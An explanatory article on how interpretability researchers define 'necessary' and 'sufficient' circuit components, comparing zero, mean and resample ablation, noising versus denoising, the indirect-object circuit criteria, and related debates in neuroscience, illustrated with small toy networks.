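# Necessary and sufficient components of neural circuits: how the definitions work and where they disagree

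## What does it mean to call a component necessary or sufficient?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. They often report that some part of a network is "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, searched a language model called pythia-1b for the parts that make a verb agree in number with its subject, and scored the candidates on both properties. They concluded that 18 neurons and a single attention head carry most of the agreement signal. The meaning of such a result depends on how the researchers define the two words, and definitions in the field differ enough that the same part can meet one definition but not another.

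### Components, circuits and interventions

A neural network is a large arithmetic calculation that can be drawn as a graph, with operations as nodes and arrows showing which results feed into which later operations. A component is any part of this graph that an experimenter can change separately. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the usual components are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP layer. Connections also count as components, because an experimenter can change what passes along one arrow without changing the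 others.

As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream after a given layer is the original input plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. This makes these components easy to experiment on, because an experimenter can replace one term of the sum with other numbers and let the rest of the calculation run. The numbers a component outputs on a given input are its activation.

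A behaviour is something the network does on a class of inputs, such as continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". A target prompt is an input on which the behaviour occurs. A corrupted prompt is a similar input changed so that the behaviour does not occur, such as "The key to the cabinet". An output metric measures the behaviour as a single number computed from the network's output. Yao and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, which they call the agreement gap.

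An intervention is a run in which the experimenter forces some activations to chosen values. Barez and colleagues write its effect as a difference. If M is the output metric and S the set of components under test, then

effect of S on input x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activations of S replaced).

Ablation replaces a component's activation so that it no longer carries its normal information. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the value the component takes on another input, often a corrupted prompt.

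A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the network. The complement is usually far larger than the circuit, which matters when someone claims that the circuit can produce the behaviour alone.

### What the logical senses leave open

Logic textbooks define "necessary" and "sufficient" through the conditional "if A, then B". When the conditional is true, A is sufficient for B and B is necessary for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk. Being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. On this account the two relations are converses, so showing that A is sufficient for B also shows that B is necessary for A.

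The textbook account of necessity fails when applied literally to a network. Every attention head is present on every run, so "If the network chose the right verb, head 5 was present" is true, and so is the same sentence about any other head, even one that does nothing. The encyclopedia entry notes that, more generally, the textbook account makes any truth a necessary condition for every statement. A definition that makes every component necessary for everything isn't useful, so researchers must have in mind what would happen if the component were missing or different.

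An example in the same entry shows why watching the network is not enough either. "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar" could be true because Solange's contributions make seminars good, or because Solange can tell which seminars will be good and attends those. Similarly, a neuron that is active whenever the network is about to answer correctly could help produce the correct answer, or it could just respond to signs that the answer will be correct. Only an intervention on the neuron can distinguish these two cases.

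Here, "head H is necessary" means that the behaviour fails without H, and "head H is sufficient" means that H alone is enough to produce it. Both claims are incomplete as stated. They are also no longer converses of each other, so a researcher who has tested one still has to run a different experiment to test the other.

Neither sentence specifies how to bring about the "without" or the "alone". Removing H could mean setting its output to zero, but H may never output zero in normal operation. Replacing the output with its mean or a resampled value instead can reverse the verdict on whether H is necessary. Claims of sufficiency have the same gap, because testing "H alone" requires changing everything except H. Yao and colleagues don't do this because, they write, the complement of a single component is hard to define. They call a component sufficient if giving it the activation from the paired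 sentence shifts the predicted verb towards the one that fits that sentence. Definitions can also differ within one work. In the main text of their survey, Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it carries activations from a corrupted prompt. In their mathematical appendix, a component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and the test of sufficiency starts from a corrupted prompt and inserts the component's activation from a target prompt. A component whose removal halves the output metric is therefore necessary by the main text's definition but not by the appendix's.

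Whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on the inputs. Yao and colleagues searched for their circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. They had to check other constructions separately, because a head that matters for "the keys to the cabinet" may not matter for "the keys that the man lost". Most published scores are also averages over a dataset, which can hide prompts on which the component makes no difference.

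"Necessary" is also ambiguous when applied to a group of heads. It could mean that each head is necessary, or only that the behaviour fails when all of them are removed together. If several components can do the same job, the second claim can be true while the first is false. Sufficiency is even more clearly a property of sets. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports on simulated fly circuits, including a 148-neuron circuit for walking. The full set passes the sufficiency test at the tolerance used in earlier work, and three of its interneurons (cells that connect other neurons) are individually necessary. In another simulated fly model, of the ventral nerve cord, the interface alone reproduces most of the response, so a nearly empty circuit counts as sufficient. Passing the test therefore shows very little in that model, but readers can't tell this without seeing the baseline.

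Finding one sufficient set also doesn't rule out others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the mistake of showing that intervening on a set S changes the output and then calling S *the* mechanism. The experiment doesn't support the claim that S is unique or necessary.

### Lesions, stimulation and the quarrel in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were using the terms "necessary" and "sufficient", and arguing about them, long before researchers began ablating attention heads. Later authors usually go back to the statement by Kupfermann and Weiss (1978) in *The command neuron concept*. A "command neuron" was supposed to be a single cell that sets off a whole behaviour, but most authors used the term for any neuron that evoked some response when stimulated. Kupfermann and Weiss had been studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like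 an ideal candidate, but stimulating it never evoked any behaviour and only altered activity already under way. Other researchers were still calling the corresponding cells in related species command neurons.

Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for the initiation of a given behaviour. To test this, the experimenter first records how the neuron fires while a stimulus produces the behaviour. The experimenter then removes the neuron, and if the stimulus no longer elicits the response, the neuron is necessary. If firing the neuron in its normal pattern produces the complete response, the neuron is sufficient. Kupfermann and Weiss also recognised that a group of neurons may meet both criteria together even though no member does alone, and they called such a group a "command system". In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990),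 they wrote that the criteria "had been long used in other contexts" and granted that their scheme was "not without problems".

The tools have since improved, notably with optogenetics, which lets experimenters switch chosen neurons on and off with light, but the reasoning has stayed much the same. Experimenters inactivate a population of neurons to test whether it is necessary, and activate it to test whether it is sufficient. Ablating an attention head and copying in its activation closely resemble these two procedures.

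Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argued that the usage is a logical fallacy that leads to wrong conclusions. A Nature editorial, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), described two of their cases. The fruit-fly gene *eyeless* is often called "necessary and sufficient" for the development of a retina, but the retina needs other genes too, so *eyeless* is not strictly sufficient. By contrast, the Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fishes and amphibians, was not classified as a command neuron because it does not meet the strict criteria. Yoshihara and Yoshihara recommend the phrase "indispensable and inducing" instead, though they would prefer that authors explain the limits of each experiment. When the editorial was published, Nature found that only their own paper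 had used the new phrase.

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defended the established terms. They argue that biologists use them to summarise two experiments, not to define a class of objects as a geometer defines squares. A gene is necessary for a process if knocking out its function stops the process, and sufficient if adding function makes the process happen in excess, or at a time or place where it normally does not. Biologists who call a gene sufficient do not mean that its DNA would carry out the process in a test tube of water. A gene can also be sufficient without being necessary, as is the case with redundant genes.

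A necessary component can be either "permissive" or "instructive", a distinction that critics tend to confuse with necessity itself. Petrol is permissive for a car because the car does not move without it, but a full tank makes the car no faster than half a tank. The accelerator pedal is instructive because pressing it harder changes the speed. Removal experiments give the same result for both, and only an experiment that increases the component's activity can distinguish them.

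This seems right up to a point. A technical term may depart from logic if its users agree on what it means, so the charge of fallacy fails. But Anderson and Sternberg concede that the terms are ambiguous when experiments act on populations. Some neurons in a population may be responsible for the effect of activation and others for the effect of inhibition, so that no single neuron has both properties. They mention a pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies. One could argue that activating just one of the two is enough to start feeding, but that both must be inhibited to stop it. Their remedy is to write "as a population". They also accept that it matters how a component is removed. An animal needs days or weeks to recover from a surgical lesion, which gives the rest of the brain time to compensate. Rapid reversible inhibition has produced effects where lesions of the same structure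 produced none.

Another objection, which doesn't depend on logic, comes from Grace Lindsay's essay for The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*. Lindsay points out that a behaviour needs many circumstances that are only jointly sufficient, and that neuroscientists almost never know them all. For instance, chemical signals can change how the circuits downstream of a neuron respond, and the experimenter usually has no record of that state. Another laboratory with a slightly different set-up may then reach the opposite conclusion. "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim", Lindsay writes. Necessity is conditional too. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that several studies had found unnecessary for retrieving memories. Researchers who relied on those studies could have missed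 that activating it is sufficient for retrieval. The finding that it is unnecessary holds only for the conditions those studies tested.

In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2017) would call such results "relatively sufficient" and "contingent necessary", and adds that most of them hold only on average over trials and animals. He mainly objects that "to intervene is not to explain", since these results describe what the scientist has to do to switch a behaviour on or off.

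Lindsay's worry about hidden conditions applies much less to artificial networks. An experimenter can read every activation, repeat a run exactly and record what each component was doing, so the definition of a claim can include its conditions. Gomez-Marin's complaint applies even with this better access, because a researcher may know precisely which heads switch a behaviour on and still be unable to describe what they compute.

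### A network with three components

A network with three components is enough to compare the definitions. The components, P, Q and K, all receive the prompt directly. P and Q are detectors that each output 1 on target prompts and 0 on corrupted prompts. K outputs 1 on every prompt. The network takes the larger of P and Q, adds K, and outputs "yes" if the sum is at least 1.4.

| Input | P | Q | K | max(P, Q) + K | Answer |
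|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | "yes" |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | "no" |

The behaviour to explain is the answer "yes" on target prompts. The output metric can be the answer itself or the sum, which also reflects changes too small to flip the answer. Any subset of the three components is a possible circuit, and the remaining components are its complement. For example, the complement of {P, K} is {Q}.

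The replacement values follow from the table. Zero ablation sets a component to 0. Over a dataset with equally many target and corrupted prompts, the mean is 0.5 for P and Q and 1 for K. Resampling from a corrupted prompt gives 0 for P and Q and 1 for K. Without an intervention, any threshold above 1 and up to 2 would produce the same answers. The exact threshold of 1.4 matters only when an intervention moves the sum to a value between 1 and 2.

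## How do ablation and patching experiments define the two properties?

Most experiments on circuits rely on one of three definitions. Take a target prompt, a corrupted prompt and a set S of components.

- S is necessary if the behaviour on the target prompt fails when the experimenter ablates S.
- S is sufficient in isolation if the behaviour on the target prompt survives when the experimenter ablates the complement of S.
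- S is sufficient to restore the behaviour if the behaviour appears on the corrupted prompt once the experimenter gives S the activations it has on the target prompt.

Each definition still needs an output metric and a threshold for "fails", "survives" or "appears".

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested the same circuits for necessity and for sufficiency in isolation. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that kept the prediction error below a chosen level while it mean-ablated everything else. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues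 ablated only the circuits, performance dropped severely, so they call their circuits necessary and sufficient.

The necessity result is more informative than the sufficiency result. The algorithm selected circuits that kept the error low on their own, so any circuit it returned had to be sufficient. It did not select for circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour, so the test of necessity could have failed.

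*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies the same two tests to parts of a single weight matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and counts how many parts it takes to pass each. The two counts can differ. In other networks the gap between the tests is large, and either test can require more parts.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. When each circuit has 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 reach at least 95% of the full network's probability for the next word. Ablating the same circuits cuts that probability to a fifth or less on only 11 prompts. In a control, ablating 11 random neurons changed almost nothing. For the words "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduces the prediction, but ablating it leaves much of the probability intact. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways.

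*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It looks for the connections that four models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, use to represent whether something is alive. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduces faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while the circuits that can sustain the behaviour are often large. A behaviour that needs many components would be expected to show this pattern, since losing a few of them is enough to break it. The paper describes the result as a "compact necessary core", which is true of the 20 connections as a group but not necessarily of each one.

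### Four combinations of direction and set

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break an ablation experiment down into six choices. Two of these, which give four combinations, determine what kind of claim the experiment can support. The first is the direction, which is whether to start from the target prompt and destroy information or start from the corrupted prompt and restore it. The second is whether to change the circuit or its complement.

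| Starting prompt | Intervention | Result expected of a good circuit | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Ablate the circuit | Behaviour fails | Necessity |
| Target | Ablate the complement | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency in isolation |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Behaviour returns | Sufficiency to restore |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | Behaviour stays absent | Whether the rest of the network can restore the behaviour without the circuit |

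Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies. Four ablated the complement, three restored the circuit, and no two matched on all six choices.

Restoring a circuit and ablating its complement both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but restoring lets the rest of the model contribute more. When an experimenter copies a circuit's activations from the target prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, the components outside the circuit still work, and those in later layers can use the restored activations to complete the task. As Miller and colleagues point out, information from the target prompt can then travel along connections outside the circuit. Ablating the complement blocks those connections.

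An extreme case is the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens before any layer has processed them. Copying all the embeddings of the target prompt into the corrupted run makes that run identical to a run on the target prompt. The embeddings are therefore sufficient to restore every behaviour of the network, although they compute nothing.

Barez and colleagues conflate the two senses of sufficiency in their appendix. They define S as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when "only S is active", but their restoration test leaves everything else active too.

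### The indirect-object circuit

Much of the vocabulary for evaluating circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A logit is the score that a network gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The paper's output metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

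The circuit they proposed contains 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

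Ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A proposed circuit could therefore leave out these backup heads and still reproduce the behaviour in isolation. This made the researchers doubt that working in isolation was enough, so they set three criteria. Let M be the full network, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference with everything outside C ablated. C \ R means C without the components in R, and R ∪ {v} means R with the component v added.

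- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ R) − F(M \ R)| is small for every subset R of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a subset R of C \ {v} for which |F(C \ (R ∪ {v})) − F(C \ R)| is large.

Faithfulness measures how sufficient the circuit is on its own. Completeness requires the circuit and the full network to respond similarly when the same set of components, R, is ablated in both. If R is the whole circuit C, the network without C must do no better than a fully ablated network, so completeness also requires the circuit as a group to be necessary. Minimality requires each component to matter, but the experimenter may remove others first, so a component with a backup can still qualify.

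The network with components P, Q and K shows what the criteria add. Here the sum max(P, Q) + K replaces the logit difference, and ablating a component means resampling it from the corrupted prompt. The full network and the circuit {P} both score 2 on the target prompt, so {P} is faithful. It isn't complete, because removing P lowers the circuit's score to 1 but leaves the full network's at 2. The circuit {P, Q} meets all three criteria, and P is needed in it because removing P lowers the score once Q is gone. Adding K would make the circuit non-minimal, because K outputs 1 on both prompts and resampling it never changes the sum.

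The indirect-object circuit did well on faithfulness. It recovered 87% of the original logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56. Completeness was harder to assess, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, the gaps were small. They then built subsets one component at a time, choosing each component to make the gap as large as possible, and found a subset with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore not complete by their own definition. Every component passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low enough that some passed by changing the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

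They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the "negative" heads, which make the correct name less likely. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it scored better on this criterion than the fuller circuit despite omitting known parts of the mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as a general, unsolved problem. A circuit can seem to recover the whole behaviour with only half of the helpful components if it also leaves out the harmful ones.

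Even the 87% figure depends partly on the procedure. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads and respected the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave higher scores than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing the two averages. The choice of ablation value also changes the score. Scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

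### Circuits that pass the criteria and shouldn't

Niels and Iván, participants in the winter 2023–24 ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, looked for small networks in which the three formulas do not match their plain-language descriptions. They used zero ablation throughout.

In one example, a task has two halves. Component A does one half, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other. B₁ normally inhibits B₂, which takes over only when an experimenter ablates B₁. The circuit scores 1 for doing the whole task and 0.5 for doing half of it.

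| Circuit C | F(C) | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B₁, B₂} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, B₁} | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| {A, B₂} | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| {B₁, B₂} | 0.5 | no | no | yes |
| {A}, {B₁} or {B₂} | 0.5 | no | no | yes |

The circuit {A, B₁} produces the behaviour by itself on every ordinary run. It still fails completeness, because removing B₁ reduces the circuit to 0.5 but leaves the full network at 1. A complete circuit has to include B₂, which does nothing unless someone ablates B₁. Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against this requirement. Whether to include B₂ seems to depend on what the circuit is for. An explanation of an ordinary run can leave it out, but anyone who wants to disable the behaviour has to take it into account.

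Their post also mistakenly lists the empty circuit as complete. The definition covers the case where R is empty, and in that case the circuit scores 0 and the network scores 1, which is the largest possible gap. The same case makes every complete circuit faithful, so the two criteria are not independent. Niels and Iván object to this because a bad completeness score may only reflect that the circuit is unfaithful.

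In the other, more damaging example, component A performs a task perfectly by itself. The network adds A's output to those of two other components, which always output −1 and +1 and so cancel. If an experimenter sets just one of these two to zero, the sum is wrong and the score drops from 1 to 0. Each component of {A, −1, +1} therefore passes the minimality test, and the whole set is faithful, complete and minimal. But {A} also meets all three criteria, with a third as many components.

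The formula fails because it adds and removes components one at a time, whereas the constants can be removed without loss only as a pair. Niels and Iván conclude that a test of minimality should cover every subset. In the same example, the circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, but removing one of its components makes it complete. Merging the two constants into a single component makes the full network non-minimal, because that component can be removed without loss. Whether a set counts as minimal can thus depend on how finely the researcher has divided the network.

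This case depends on zero ablation, because mean ablation would leave a constant output unchanged. But mean ablation would also make two components each look necessary if their outputs varied from prompt to prompt but always cancelled each other out.

### Noising and denoising

Wang and colleagues started from the target prompt in all these tests. Activation patching, which copies activations between two prompts, can work in either direction. Noising runs the target prompt with some activations copied from the corrupted prompt, and denoising runs the corrupted prompt with some activations copied from the target prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda define two properties, neither of which implies the other: a component is "necessary to maintain" the behaviour if noising it breaks the behaviour, and "sufficient to restore" the behaviour if denoising it brings the behaviour back.

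Patching lets the experimenter choose which information to change. The prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ only in the landmark, so patching between them finds the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the network represents the language.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between the patching directions with an invented network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component affects the prediction. The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

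Noising the embedding of either word, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so each of them is necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient. Restoring only the head gives the neuron "Nobel" but not "Peace", and restoring only the embedding of "Peace" leaves it without "Nobel". Restoring the neuron works because its copied activation comes from a run in which it had received both words. Any late component's activation on the target prompt likewise contains the results of all the earlier computation it depends on, so calling the neuron sufficient doesn't mean that it can work without the head.

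Ablating the complement gives a different result for the same neuron. On the target prompt, with the head noised, the neuron receives a random word in place of "Nobel" and doesn't respond. So the neuron is sufficient to restore "Prize" but not sufficient in isolation. Whether the head counts as necessary also depends on the test. Noising the head destroys the behaviour, but if the experimenter starts from the corrupted prompt and restores everything except the head, the neuron's copied activation brings "Prize" back.

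Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful denoising experiment identifies a "cross-section" of the circuit, a stage through which all the relevant information passes, and not necessarily the whole circuit. They show this more precisely with path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. Restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back "Prize". To keep the behaviour while noising everything else, the experimenter must leave intact both of these connections and a third, from the head to the neuron.

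The results for P, Q and K look different, because these components work in parallel.

| Set S | Sum after noising S | Answer | Sum after denoising S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {P} | 2 | "yes" | 2 | "yes" |
| {Q} | 2 | "yes" | 2 | "yes" |
| {K} | 2 | "yes" | 1 | "no" |
| {P, Q} | 1 | "no" | 2 | "yes" |

Noising any single component leaves the answer unchanged, because either P or Q is enough to produce "yes". An experimenter who only noised one component at a time would wrongly conclude that no component matters. Denoising identifies both detectors, since restoring either one turns "no" into "yes". Here, denoising a set also gives the same result as resample-ablating its complement. No component receives input from another, so both experiments produce the same activations. The distinction between restoring a behaviour and sustaining it in isolation matters only when components feed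 into one another, as the head and the neuron do.

Patching in either direction misses K, because it replaces a 1 with a 1. Yet the network cannot output "yes" without K, since max(P, Q) is at most 1 and the threshold is 1.4. Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses any that establish that the answer is a country.

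*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this point for a simplified network. In this network, component i contributes its activation αᵢ multiplied by a fixed weight βᵢ, and δᵢ is the difference between its activations on the two prompts. The effect of patching the component depends on βᵢδᵢ, and the effect of removing it depends on βᵢαᵢ. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. K is an extreme case, with β = 1, α = 1 and δ = 0.

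### Which direction tests which property?

Researchers usually use noising to test for necessity and denoising to test for sufficiency. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, follows this convention in its options. Its documentation recommends noising for finding "which components must be intact" and denoising for finding "which components alone flip the call". It lists zero ablation separately, for measuring the effect of removing a component.

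The main text of *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) follows the convention, but the caption of the accompanying diagram reverses the terms. In the caption, copying corrupted activations into a clean run reveals "sufficient components", and copying clean activations into a corrupted run reveals "necessary components". By that definition, P and Q in the table above would be necessary because denoising finds them, even though the answer stays "yes" when either one is missing.

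The labels in the caption were probably swapped by mistake. The caption could also be describing what negative results show. If noising P leaves the answer at "yes", then the remaining components, Q and K, are sufficient in isolation. If denoising the "Nobel" head fails to bring back "Prize", then something else is needed as well. Those inferences are sound, but they concern the components that the experimenter left alone, which the caption doesn't mention. Such slips are easy to make, and Heimersheim and Nanda's own paper has "denoising" in one sentence where the argument requires "noising".

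Some disagreements over the labels come from different definitions rather than mistakes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* counts an intervention on S as evidence of sufficiency if it shifts the network's average output in any direction. By this definition, {P, Q} is sufficient to change the output, because noising P and Q together shifts the answer from "yes" to "no". Heimersheim and Nanda would report the same run as evidence that {P, Q} is necessary. The paper still endorses their advice to test in both directions. It adds that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, so the experimenter needs to state what is held fixed.

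The direction itself can be a matter of description. In the sentence pairs of Yao and colleagues, neither sentence is corrupted, since "key" and "keys" each have their own correct verb. They call the sentence they run the base and the sentence they copy from the source. If G is the agreement gap, their scores for a component are

necessity = (G on the base − G after mean ablation) / G on the base

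sufficiency = (G on the base − G after copying from the source) / (G on the base − G on the source).

A sufficiency score of 1 means that copying the component's activation has the same effect as changing the subject of the sentence. Copying an activation from the "keys" prompt into the "key" prompt is noising if the behaviour of interest is choosing "is", and denoising if it is choosing "are". When components are redundant, the score can depend on which prompt is the base. If the sum replaces G, the sufficiency formula gives P a score of 1 when the corrupted prompt is the base and 0 when the target prompt is the base.

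## Why do zero, mean and resample ablation give different verdicts?

Every test of necessity or of sufficiency in isolation replaces some activations, and the result depends on both the component and the replacement value. Let A(x) be the normal activation of component A on prompt x, and let D be a reference dataset, the prompts from which the experimenter takes replacement values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual methods by what they substitute for A(x).

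| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Information deleted | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything A outputs, including what never varies | None |
| Mean | The average of A(x′) over all x′ in D | Differences between the prompts in D | The average, and so whatever is constant across D |
| Resample | A(x′) for one x′ drawn from D | Whatever is specific to x | Whatever is constant across D, plus details of x′ |

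Suppose every prompt in D is a sentence that should end with a name, and one attention head raises the scores of all names. The head's output is much the same on every prompt, so mean and resample ablation barely change it, while zero ablation removes it. If D also contains sentences that should end in other ways, the head's output varies across D, and mean ablation removes much of its effect too.

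Resample ablation inserts details of another prompt, such as a particular wrong name. Mean ablation blends the details of many prompts, which can produce a value that the component never outputs in normal operation.

Researchers often choose x′ to match x instead of drawing it at random. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and write the replacement as A(π(x)), where π turns x into a similar prompt without the information under test. Noising is an example. Wang and colleagues combined matching with averaging by taking the mean over sentences with the same structure but unrelated names. A matched prompt shares most of its words with x, so its activations still carry information about x. For this reason, Li and Janson count counterfactual ablation as only partial. They call an ablation "total" if the replacement is statistically independent of x, as it is for all three methods in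 the table.

### The three values applied to P, Q and K

The next table gives max(P, Q) + K on a target prompt, using the example's replacement values. The threshold for "yes" is 1.4.

| Ablated set | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P} or {Q} | 2, "yes" | 2, "yes" | 2, "yes" |
| {K} | 1, "no" | 2, "yes" | 2, "yes" |
| {P, Q} | 1, "no" | 1.5, "yes" | 1, "no" |
| {P, K} or {Q, K} | 1, "no" | 2, "yes" | 2, "yes" |
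| {P, Q, K} | 0, "no" | 1.5, "yes" | 1, "no" |

K is necessary only under zero ablation, because mean and resample ablation replace its constant 1 with another 1. The pair {P, Q} is necessary under zero and resample ablation but not under mean ablation, which gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, above the threshold.

That last verdict depends on what fraction of the reference dataset's prompts are target prompts. If that fraction is p, the means of P and Q are both p, and the sum after ablating the pair is p + 1. This reaches 1.4 only if p is at least 0.4, so {P, Q} becomes necessary when target prompts fall below 40% of the dataset, even though neither the network nor the tested prompt has changed.

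Resampling from the mixed dataset, rather than from a corrupted prompt, gives a random answer. If P and Q take their values from the same random prompt, the network answers "yes" half the time. If they take them from separate random prompts, it answers "yes" three times out of four, because a single 1 is enough for a "yes". With a shared prompt, the sum averages 1.5, the same as under mean ablation, but each run gives either 1 or 2. Mean ablation gives the network an average input, and the resulting output can differ from the network's average output over individual runs.

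The smallest circuits that are sufficient in isolation change as well. On corrupted prompts, a circuit passes if the answer stays "no".

| Ablation | Tested on target prompts | Tested on target and corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | {P, K} and {Q, K} | {P, K} and {Q, K} |
| Mean | The empty set | {P, Q} |
| Resample | {P} and {Q} | {P} and {Q} |

Under mean ablation, an empty circuit passes the test on target prompts, because the three means add up to a "yes". It fails once the test includes corrupted prompts, because it still outputs "yes" where the full network outputs "no". The smallest circuit that passes on both kinds of prompt is {P, Q}. Keeping P alone isn't enough, because Q's mean of 0.5 raises the sum on a corrupted prompt to 1.5, which gives a "yes". Each detector is therefore necessary under mean ablation, although either one can replace the other under zero or resample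 ablation.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a score that takes the empty circuit as its baseline. If m is the average output metric, M the full network, C the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The empty circuit scores 0 by construction, even on prompts where it gives the right answer.

### Changing the method on the indirect-object circuit

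Miller and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in a real language model. The indirect-object circuit had recovered 87% of the logit difference in an earlier test, and they repeated that test on the same circuit with different methods.

Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores when they resampled from sentences with unrelated names than when they averaged over 100 of them. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated connections. The scores above 100% that they got by ablating connections mean that the circuit favours the correct name by a wider margin than the full network does. These scores are surprising because ablating connections removes more of the network than ablating whole heads, including any connections between the circuit's own heads that the proposed circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues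 find this worrying because ablating connections at the specified token positions best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added sentences to the reference dataset. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven per template. A small sample's average probably keeps traces of its particular names, which would interfere with the circuit. Scores were also higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

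The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores can get this large when the denominator, the full network's logit difference on the prompt, is close to zero.

The effect also appears outside GPT-2 Small, in a circuit for the "docstring" task, in which a four-layer model completes the documentation of Python functions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, this circuit scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads. Miller and colleagues point out that the discoverers might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had replaced them with means.

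### Corrupting the prompt with noise or with another word

The way an experimenter corrupts a prompt can also change which components seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two methods. One adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words. The other, symmetric token replacement, replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In both cases, Zhang and Nanda used denoising to measure how much of the behaviour returned.

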